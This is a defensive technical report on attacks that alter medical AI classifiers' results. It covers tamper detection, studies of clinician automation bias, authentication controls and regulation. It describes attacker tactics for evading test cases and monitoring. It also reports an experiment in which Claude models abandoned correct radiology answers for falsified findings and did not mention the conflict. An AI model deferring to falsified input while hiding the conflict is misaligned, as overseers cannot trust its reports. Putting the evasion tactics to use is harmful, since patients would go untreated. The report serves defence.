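A hospital can also send test cases through the system. It should compare each result with the output the approved classifier gave earlier for the same image, not with the patient's diagnosis. A classifier that is 90% accurate gets about 6 of 60 diagnoses wrong without any tampering, and randomly flipping 5% of the results raises that only to about 8. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single difference from the earlier outputs is enough to raise the alarm.

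If the attacker flips each result with probability *f*, the chance that *n* test cases include at least one flipped result is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For 60 cases and 5% flipping, the chance is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

| Results flipped at random | Chance that 60 cases catch it | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

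The mix of test cases also matters. If the attacker hides positive results and leaves negative ones alone, only test cases with a positive output can reveal the attack. At the usual flag rate of 18%, a set of 60 contains about 11 of these. If the attacker hides 5% of positives, those 11 cases have only a 43% chance of revealing it. A test set should therefore contain a much larger share of positives than the clinic sees.

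Britain's breast screening programme already tests its human readers in a similar way. As Taib and colleagues describe, the organisers load sets of 60 difficult mammograms into each screening centre's PACS, and staff read them in their normal working environment. The correct answer for each case is known from a biopsy or three years of normal follow-up. To check AI results for tampering, a hospital would have to send the cases through the whole output path and read the results in the clinician's viewer.

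An attacker who recognises the test cases can leave their results unaltered, and the test will then miss the attack however many cases it includes. Invented names, a reserved range of patient numbers or the same images every month could all give the cases away. For ordinary quality assurance, *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology* recommends running the same stable reference set every time, which makes gradual changes easy to see but could also help an attacker recognise the cases. A hospital worried about tampering should therefore add new cases at each test and keep the list of them off the systems it is testing. It also has to remove the invented patients before anyone treats or bills them. An attacker targeting one patient has no reason to alter any other result, so these tests would probably never detect the attack.

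Real patients can serve as test cases if the hospital chooses them at random after their results have arrived, because the attacker cannot know in advance which results to leave unaltered. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal. In the worked example, an attacker who hides 9 true positives leaves 829 patients cleared, and a random sample of 60 has about a 49% chance of including at least one of the 9. But the classifier itself missed another 10 diseased patients, and a radiologist who finds disease in a cleared patient can't tell from the image whether the classifier missed it or an attacker changed the result.

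### Comparing the server's log with the patient record

To tell the two apart, the hospital needs to know what the classifier originally returned. The serving software can log each result as soon as it computes it, and a separate program can later compare the log with the patient record. The 9 hidden positives would appear as 9 mismatches, and the swap as 18. Because the comparison doesn't depend on rates or chance, it can detect a change to a single patient's result.

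In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 493.1291 Standard* (2011) requires laboratories to have an adequate system for ensuring that results are sent accurately from data entry to the final report. The rule covers laboratory tests, but the same check makes sense for AI findings.

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard log for medical AI that adds an entry each time a model runs. Each entry records the model version, patient, time, input and output. In a New York pilot, a model that predicts missed appointments generated 2.9 million entries in 244 days, so a large health system can log results at this scale. The pilots used the entries to study how the models behaved. A log used to detect tampering must meet some further requirements.

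The log has to hold its own copy of the result. In the Bern pilot, the entries pointed to cells in the hospital's database, which made the log easier to add to the existing system. If an attacker altered one of those cells, the log would point to the altered value and match the record. Noori and colleagues recommend pointers as a way to expose less patient data, so storing a copy means giving up some privacy. A hash of the result would also detect the change, but it would not keep a yes/no result secret, since anyone could hash both answers and see which one matches.

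An attacker who can change the record must not be able to change the log. MedLog receives entries through a write-only connection, but later messages can add outputs to an existing entry, so the log server should authenticate every sender. The log should also be tamper-evident, so that it reveals changes made by someone with an administrator's account.

The log also has to be complete. MedLog allows hospitals to save space by logging only a sample, but if the log holds a tenth of the results, the comparison has a one-in-ten chance of catching a change to one patient's result. The program should also look for findings without a log entry, because someone may have planted them, and for log entries without a finding, because someone may have deleted the finding.

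A hospital should probably keep the log for as long as it keeps the finding, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. The FAMOS platform kept its raw data for 30 days, and Luis and colleagues lost the flag-rate data from one of their two sites because they extracted them too late.

Some mismatches will be legitimate. In Bern, the log would contain first-hour alarms that the hospital deliberately withheld from physicians. At Mayo Clinic, radiologists can edit some AI measurements before adding them to their reports, so a comparison there should use the stored AI finding instead of the report. The program has to account for such rules, or staff will soon ignore its warnings.

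The comparison fails if an attacker who controls the serving software changes the label before the software logs it. The hospital then has to rerun a clean copy of the model, so each log entry should identify the exact image and model version.

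## What clinicians do when the AI result is wrong

When an altered result gets past every technical check, harm to the patient depends on whether a clinician acts on it. Researchers have studied this by deliberately showing clinicians wrong AI results, which look the same to them as results altered by an attacker.

Many of these experiments found automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may overlook the signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI and corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra work. A radiologist is in a similar position, since agreeing with "no finding" takes no extra work, while disagreeing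 means describing the finding and perhaps ordering another scan.

### False alarms and false all-clears

If a clinician accepts a false alarm, a healthy patient gets unnecessary tests or treatment, though the next test may well expose the error before treatment starts. Accepting a false all-clear leaves a sick patient untreated, and the patient may not be tested again until they get worse. Knowable Magazine calls this second error "automation complacency" and gives the example of software that misses blood in the brain on a scan.

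Older research on automation instead distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. An omission error means missing something the automation failed to flag, and a commission error means giving up a correct judgement because of a wrong automated cue (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*). These terms don't correspond exactly to false all-clears and false alarms. For example, a radiologist who sees a tumour and then dismisses it because the software reports none has accepted a false all-clear but made a commission error.

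### Two experiments from 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast findings. The radiologists believed an AI program was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

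| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to the radiology news site Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these ratings wrong.

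The gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap also includes the help they got from correct suggestions.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, as Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased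 AI, despite explanations*.

About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. With a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density, which should have warned the clinicians. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This drop was slightly smaller than in the group without heatmaps, but the difference could be due to chance.

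### Newer trials

Most trials from 2025 and 2026 also found that wrong outputs make clinicians less accurate. The trials' results differ on false alarms and on how well experience protects clinicians.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 false alarms. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) returned to respiratory failure and focused on the treatment decisions of 259 clinicians. Of these, 125 saw all of the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

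In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents invented breast cases with either a correct or a deliberately wrong estimate of cancer risk. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms on nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries.

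The table shows the share of correct decisions without AI, followed by an arrow and the share with a wrong AI result. For the residents, the first figure is the share with a correct AI estimate.

| Readers | Diseased patients whom the AI cleared | Healthy patients whom the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening readers (Taib and colleagues) | 71% → 39% | 21% → 39% |
| Hospital clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues, 2025) | 69% → 59% | 60% → 45% |
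| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 92% → 48% | 76% → 48% |
| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 88% → 96% | 92% → 92% |
| Inexperienced aneurysm readers | Not tested | 63% → 23% |
| Very experienced aneurysm readers | Not tested | 63% → 63% |

The breast screening readers read healthy women's mammograms more accurately when the AI raised a false alarm than when they had no AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the AI had marked three places with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers, and an attacker who planted a false alarm with a score of 95 would probably mislead more of them.

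When the program had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second than without AI (0.44 instead of 0.47), which suggests that they searched less thoroughly.

The advanced residents resisted wrong results much better than the most experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, probably in part because the errors were easier to spot. The false risk estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents read descriptions of the findings instead of interpreting images. The advanced residents' median confidence in the false estimates was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. The sample was also small, with each of the residents' percentages in the table based on only about 25 answers.

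*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports an automation bias rate of only about 7%. AI improved the participants' performance overall. Time pressure did not make automation bias more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe, which matters in an emergency department.

### Wrong advice from language models

AI training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Because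 the score covers all six cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger. About 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, most of them with advice from GPT-4. All the errors in the advice were GPT-4's own. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, the radiologists gave the same answer 25% to 31% of the time. The figure was 30% when the advice included step-by-step reasoning, but 63% to 80% when a wrong diagnosis came first in a ranked list of five. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without advice, so automation bias does not explain all of this agreement.

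### When the clinician sees the result

One experiment suggests that having clinicians read the image before they see the AI result does very little to protect them from wrong results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. When the radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision, it misled them in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

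Reading first still has one advantage if the hospital saves the clinician's opinion before showing the AI result. Software can then count how often the two disagree, and that count would jump if an attack reversed every AI result.

Heatmaps cut both of these rates to about 17%, although they had not significantly helped the clinicians who saw biased models in 2023. The difference may come from how the researchers produced the errors. A biased model's heatmap is consistent with its wrong answer because it shows how the model reached that answer. Pesapane's team changed the recommendation after the model had run, so the heatmap probably still matched the original recommendation. An output integrity attack that changes only the label would create the same mismatch, but a careful attacker would also replace or delete the heatmap. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because the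 radiologists always read with heatmaps last, after seeing the mammograms twice.

In some proposed workflows, radiologists would spend less time on cases that the AI classifies as low risk, or not read them at all. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a study in which AI classified 58.2% of standard mammograms and 68.1% of three-dimensional ones as low risk. For the three-dimensional ones, 99.8% of the AI's negative results were correct. That figure is high largely because few screened women have cancer. If 6 in 1,000 do, clearing every woman without looking at her mammogram would be correct 99.4% of the time.

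Any such figure also holds only if nobody has tampered with the results. If an attacker changes a positive to a negative and radiologists don't read cleared cases, no radiologist will see the case and catch the error. The hospital would then depend on radiologists reading a random sample of cleared cases, which is unlikely to include any particular patient.

Hiding doubtful results can lead clinicians to miss needed treatment. The other 134 clinicians in the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues used a version that withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. They gave unnecessary treatment about as often as clinicians without AI, but they failed to give needed treatment in 42% of decisions, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a negative one, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that.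 A hospital that blocks results with invalid signatures could cause the same misunderstanding. Its viewer should state that there is no valid AI result and that the patient still needs a full reading.

### Whether human review is enough

Most medical classifiers only advise. The clinician has the image, knows the patient and can overrule a result that doesn't fit, so an attacker who alters the result has not yet altered the diagnosis. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the hope that humans and AI will catch each other's errors, but adds that recent studies call that hope into question.

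Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. This is evidence in favour of human review, because radiologists who discount correct predictions should be harder to mislead with false ones. But the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, though both may rest on the same image. A false result that agrees with a radiologist's vague suspicion could therefore make the radiologist much too confident.

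In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues had radiologists review the decisions of a first reader, which was either another radiologist or an AI program. The reviewers' odds of correcting a wrong decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI, mostly because they dismissed its false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They are therefore a weaker defence against false all-clears, which are the more dangerous error. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI program.

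*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that when at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to take a second look. But the count leaves out the cases where human review fails because most of the radiologists agreed with a wrong result.

Human review reduces the harm from altered results, but it is not enough on its own. It should work best when an attacker reverses every result, because clinicians would repeatedly see results that contradict obvious findings. It is least reliable when an attacker changes a single positive to a negative and the disease is hard to see. At Mardin, the physician who read the X-rays without clinical information found only about half of the pneumothoraces.

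Warnings can make human review more effective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians, in which ChatGPT's advice on three of six cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. A similar warning could expose an altered result, as long as the attacker cannot also change the warning.

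A hospital might instead ask an AI agent to check the result, but agents can be misled too. Roy and colleagues had four of Anthropic's Claude models answer yes/no questions about radiology images, then gave them a false finding. The strongest model abandoned its correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from an image-analysis tool, and in 10 of 13 when the same finding appeared as a radiologist's opinion. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the conflict, so someone reading them afterwards would not have noticed anything wrong. The two versions also differed in how the finding reached the model, so the word "radiologist" may not explain the difference.

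### Objections to the evidence

Many of the experiments are small. Pesapane's team tested six radiologists and Taib's tested ten, so their percentages could easily differ in a larger group. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the two studies of respiratory failure found it among hundreds of clinicians.

Wrong results were also far more common than in normal practice, making up 30% of the recommendations in Pesapane's study and nearly half of the cases in Taib and colleagues' study. This could bias the findings in either direction. Frequent errors may make participants suspicious, whereas months of reliable results in a hospital could make clinicians more trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the figures from Dratsch and colleagues directly to practice, partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

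None of the experiments with planted errors put real patients at risk, so participants may have taken less care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did realistic tasks than in studies with paid online workers. This concern applies less to the mammography experiments, in which wrong results misled radiologists even on a familiar task. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* involved real patients and found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. But it did not test wrong assessments, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have caught them.

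The most important objection to applying this evidence to output integrity attacks is that no attacker chose the errors. A commercial program had missed the cancers in the study by Taib and colleagues, so they were probably hard to see. An attacker who changes a true positive to a negative hides disease that the classifier detected, and a radiologist may also find it easier to spot. However, an attacker with access to the scores could pick patients just above the threshold, whose signs of disease may be faint. Such an attacker could also alter so few results that clinicians never have reason to distrust the software.

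## Authenticating every system that can send or change a result

Clinicians often accept false results, so a hospital has to make it hard for anyone to alter a result before a clinician sees it. In the Pestilence demonstration, in the Triton takeover, and on Orthanc servers with the old default, attackers did not have to prove their identity. Hospitals should require every system on the output path to prove its identity, and let each one do only what its job requires.

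The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), distinguishes between authenticating entities and authenticating information. Entities are the people and machines at either end of a connection. Authenticating information means checking that data came from a trusted source and that nobody has altered it since. Passwords and certificates identify the person or machine at the other end, but on their own they can't show where a result originated.

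### Controls for each part of the path

The prediction interface is the part of the serving software that accepts images and returns results. Every program that calls it should have its own credential, so that the hospital can withdraw one without cutting off the others. The research organisation RAND recommends giving each application a unique token and the fewest privileges it needs. ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), a study by the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends the OAuth 2.0 protocol for these interfaces. With OAuth, an authorisation server gives a program a token that normally expires after a set time and specifies what the program may do. A gateway in front of the model checks the token on each request. The router that sends scans to a classifier might get a token that lets it request predictions but not load a model or change a threshold.

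RAND matches its controls to the attacks on OWASP's list. Its controls for output integrity attacks include encryption in transit and tamper-evident logs, but not restrictions on access to the model's interface. OWASP's own countermeasures for these attacks also omit these restrictions.

HL7 v2 and DICOM connections need TLS with a certificate at each end. The receiver also has to check that the certificate matches the name the sender gives. If an archive checks a scanner's certificate but then accepts any application entity title, the scanner could give the AI server's title, and the archive would file a false finding under that name. An HL7 v2 receiver has to check the sending application in the message header against the certificate in the same way.

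Every person and machine that uses patient records or archives should have a separate account. If ten radiologists share a login, the log can't show which of them changed a finding. The FDA recommends that devices reject anything their settings don't expressly allow. The table applies that principle to a hypothetical archive.

| Account | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Add images | Add AI findings |
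| AI server | Read scans and add new findings | Replace or delete findings or scans |
| Radiologist | Read scans and findings, add a report | Change an AI finding |
| Archive administrator | Correct a finding, with a second person's approval | Use this account for everyday work |

These restrictions still help after a break-in, because an attacker with the AI server's credential could add a false finding but not replace the true one.

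Administrators of the serving software should connect through a separate interface that ordinary callers cannot reach, as they do at UCSF. The FDA recommends multi-factor authentication for system administrators and service technicians, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It also recommends that a device check the authenticity of its software and configuration before using them, which could catch a swapped label file or a raised threshold.

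At the workstation, the viewer should log users out after a period of inactivity. Otherwise anyone who sits down at an unattended screen can act as the radiologist.

### One connection, step by step

Suppose the AI server has to send "pneumothorax: positive" to the archive. The hospital runs its own certificate authority, a system that issues a signed certificate to each machine. The certificate contains the machine's name and public key. With TLS 1.3, the current version, the connection works like this:

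1. The AI server contacts the archive and sends a random number and a temporary public key.
2. The archive replies with its own random number and temporary public key. Both machines can now compute the same secret, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. The archive asks for the AI server's certificate and sends its own. It also signs a hash of the exchange so far with its private key.
4. The AI server checks that the hospital's authority issued the certificate, that it names this archive, and that it has neither expired nor been withdrawn. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.
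5. The AI server sends its own certificate and signature, and the archive makes the same checks.
6. The archive looks up the AI server in its list of permissions and finds that it may add findings.
7. The AI server sends the finding in encrypted pieces, each with a code that depends on its contents and its place in the sequence. If someone changes, repeats or reorders a piece, the check fails and the connection closes.

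The archive's own software has to perform step 6 because TLS does not include it. An archive that skips this step will accept a finding from any machine with a valid certificate.

The secret in step 2 comes from a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its original form, both machines know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The AI server picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. The archive picks *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same value:

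(*g*^*b*)^*a* = (*g*^*a*)^*b* = *g*^(*ab*) (mod *p*)

An eavesdropper sees both transmitted numbers but cannot feasibly work out the secret from them.

Key exchange alone would not stop a man-in-the-middle attack. An attacker between the two machines could agree on one secret with the AI server and another with the archive, then decrypt, change and re-encrypt everything they send each other. The signature in step 3 prevents this because it covers the temporary keys. The attacker has to substitute a different key, so the archive's signature doesn't match what the AI server received. The attacker can't produce a new signature without the archive's private key.

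Specialists in health data standards have debated whether both the sender and the receiver need certificates. In *HL7 v2 MITM*, an online discussion prompted by an attack much like Pestilence, Grieve (2020) suggested that a sender could defeat a man in the middle by properly checking the receiver's certificate. John Moehrke replied that this would not stop malicious senders. His point is decisive for output integrity attacks, because if the archive does not authenticate senders, an attacker can connect and submit a false finding without intercepting anything. Moehrke accepted an OAuth token, which suits web-based interfaces such as FHIR, as an alternative to the sender's certificate.

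### What still gets through

TLS protects one connection at a time. Suppose the AI server sends its result to an interface engine, which forwards it to the patient record. Even if both connections use TLS with certificates at each end, the engine has to decrypt the message to read it, and may rewrite some fields because the two systems use different codes. An attacker who controls the engine can change "positive" to "negative" before the engine encrypts the message again. Every TLS check will still succeed because the engine's certificate is valid, and the record system has no way to check what the AI server originally sent.

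ENISA calls for end-to-end encryption from the scanner to the model and the database. TLS provides that only if no system in between decrypts the data. A hospital could connect the AI server directly to the record, but it would lose the integration engine's translation and have one more connection to maintain. A hospital that keeps the engine should guard it as closely as the AI server. A signature sent with the result would let the receiver detect a change made along the way.

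A stolen credential also passes every check. In the OpenEMR experiment, a copied cookie gave an ordinary user the administrator's rights. A copied private key would similarly let an attacker's laptop pose as the AI server. An attacker who controls the AI server doesn't need to copy its key, because the attacker can make the server use it. The FDA acknowledges that cryptographic authentication is only as good as the secrecy of the keys and the integrity of the devices that hold them.

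Several of the FDA's recommendations limit the damage. Manufacturers should consider hardware protection for keys and make sure that a break-in at one device does not reveal the keys of others. A device that connects to an outside server should authenticate the server again for each session and limit the session's length. Multi-factor authentication helps protect people's accounts but not a server that sends results unattended. The FDA also suggests requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, for dangerous operations. This would be impractical for hundreds of results a day but reasonable for a rare operation such as changing a classifier's threshold.

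Authentication without authorisation lets any valid user overwrite a result. As an illustration, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over any given machine, independently of the others. If 200 machines can change findings, the chance of the attacker taking over at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Limiting that permission to two machines reduces the chance to about 2%. Real break-ins are not independent, since one machine often gives access to the next, but the attacker would still have to take over one of those two machines.

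*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate checks of this kind for hospital language models. The system first authenticates the user. If the model then tries to use another program, the system checks whether the model is allowed to take that action. A clinician or administrator must approve any change to a clinical record. Approving every new finding by hand would remove much of the benefit of a classifier, but approving changes to existing findings should take little time because they ought to be rare.

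### Old devices, certificates and emergencies

The most common objection is that many medical devices can't manage certificates. Grieve thought it unrealistic to expect TLS with certificates at both ends from bedside testing devices, such as blood gas machines, which often have barely any user interface. Moehrke answered that a device can obtain certificates automatically through ACME, the protocol used by Let's Encrypt. Staff can set up the device from a phone's browser, as Moehrke had just done with a web camera. But ACME doesn't verify the device's identity, so a person has to confirm it and add the device to a list of approved machines. Another participant, Vassil Peytchev, guessed that manufacturers could deliver certificates with software updates.

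Moehrke conceded that customers cannot add these protections themselves if the manufacturer did not build them in. A hospital can instead put a small router in front of an old device to encrypt its traffic. The cable between the device and the router remains unprotected, and Grieve worried about people switching cables on a busy ward. Putting devices on a separate network also reduces the number of machines that can reach them. Elliot Silver said in the same discussion that imaging departments typically do this already, but generally to manage bandwidth rather than for security.

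This objection is weaker for classifiers than for laboratory devices. An AI server is usually an ordinary computer that can run current TLS software, so any old equipment is more likely to be the system it connects to.

Certificates also need upkeep, because a connection fails when one expires. Renewing them automatically well before they expire, and warning staff if a renewal fails, prevents most of these failures. The hospital still has to decide what happens when an authentication check fails, which the FDA tells manufacturers to consider at the design stage. For a classifier that only advises, ENISA's ratings suggest that the archive should refuse any finding it can't authenticate. ENISA rates the need for integrity as critical and the need for availability as low, since radiologists can read the images without the model for a few days. The same policy would be dangerous for an urgent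 potassium result, so the laboratory would need another way to deliver it, such as a phone call.

Strict access control can also obstruct staff in an emergency. ENISA warns that complicated access rules could stop staff from getting into a broken system to repair it. Hospitals commonly solve this with "break-glass" access, which bypasses the normal restrictions, alerts the security team and leaves a record for later review. Clinicians' emergency access can be mostly read-only, because a doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to see any record in the hospital but has no reason to edit an AI finding. Technicians need broader permissions, so the hospital should keep their emergency credential locked away and replace it after each use.

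### ENISA's list for an X-ray classifier

ENISA developed its controls for a hypothetical medical practice that uses a classifier to detect osteoporosis. A scanner sends the X-ray to a computer in the practice, which forwards it, along with the patient's age, sex and body mass index, to a model in the cloud. The model returns the probability of osteoporosis, which the radiologist reads alongside the image. Copies of the image and the probability go to a cloud database.

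| Part of the system | ENISA's control | Effect on output integrity attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and practice computer | Authenticate all requests between devices | Other machines cannot pose as either one |
| Connection to the cloud model | OAuth 2.0 through a gateway, and encryption such as TLS 1.3 | Nobody can alter the probability in transit unnoticed |
| Model server | Central login, a role for each group of users, regular audits and patches | Fewer people can change how the server labels or returns results |
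| Patient database | The same login and roles, with multi-factor authentication for data scientists and administrators | Fewer people can change a stored probability |
| Logs | Each machine signs its entries, and analysts look for abnormal responses | Investigators can establish which machine made an entry |

ENISA's list presents encryption in transit as a defence against poisoning rather than output attacks. It mentions the route from the scanner to the model and the database, but not how the probability gets back to the practice. This omission makes little practical difference, because the probability comes back over the same connection and TLS protects both directions.

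Leaving radiologists out of the multi-factor authentication requirement matters more. ENISA asks for it only from data scientists and administrators with access to sensitive data, although the radiologist's computer sends the image and displays the result. Someone with a radiologist's password could therefore use the software on that computer without a second proof of identity.

The practice keeps the database files so that an auditor can examine the radiologist's diagnosis if a case goes to court. If someone later changed a stored probability from 10% to 90%, the original diagnosis would be unaffected, but a careful radiologist could look negligent. The signed logs would help the radiologist only if they included the probability itself.

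### The FDA's guidance and section 524B

In its nonbinding guidance, the FDA also advises manufacturers to authenticate messages and commands cryptographically and to avoid default or easily guessed passwords. It warns them not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks, a common type of checksum, for security. The current version dates from 3 February 2026. According to the professional society RAPS, the FDA revised the guidance under its procedure for lesser changes, partly to match its new quality regulation.

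Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, and even a USB port can count. A manufacturer that applies to market such a device must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
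- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- provide regular updates, and urgent ones for critical flaws
- list the software components in the device

The law does not mention passwords, certificates or TLS. The FDA decides whether a design is secure enough, so its recommendations have more force than their legal status suggests. In an FDA example, software for a nursing station's alarms lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably refuse to clear the product.

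Section 524B applies when a manufacturer submits an application, so a device already in use may not be covered until the manufacturer seeks permission to modify it. The section places its duties on manufacturers, and the hospital remains responsible for how it configures its interface engine and who has an account on its archive.

### HIPAA and its delayed revision

Under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, hospitals must give each user a unique identity, verify that people and systems seeking access are who they claim to be, and keep an emergency access procedure. They must also protect electronic health information from improper alteration and from unauthorised access in transit (45 CFR 164.312).

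Some of the measures most relevant to altered results are only "addressable", including encryption, checks that nobody has improperly altered stored data, and controls that detect changes in transit. A hospital must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, it must document why it is not and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. A hospital could therefore argue that HL7 v2 without TLS is acceptable on a well-protected internal network, but Pestilence is a good reason to reject that argument.

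In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter rule that would make most addressable measures mandatory and require encryption and multi-factor authentication with limited exceptions. The proposal is not law. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that HHS changed the proposal's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and that these dates are only projections. Hospitals must follow the existing rule in the meantime (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026).

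HHS published a final HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026. It amends the Privacy Rule, mainly to strengthen patients' access to their records and make it easier to share information for coordinated care (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*).

The proposed security rule would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposal does not name or define these sources. Named standards would be easier to follow but could become outdated before HHS revised them.

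### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to naming output integrity attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its list of AI-specific attacks includes data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, but not changing a finished result. The general requirement still covers that attack when it exploits a vulnerability in the system. Article 15 requires only measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks, and does not prescribe TLS or any other technology.

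An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. Article 15 will not apply to these devices until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Even then, many classifiers will be exempt. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a classifier in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. This deadline could apply to classifiers sold to public hospitals, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

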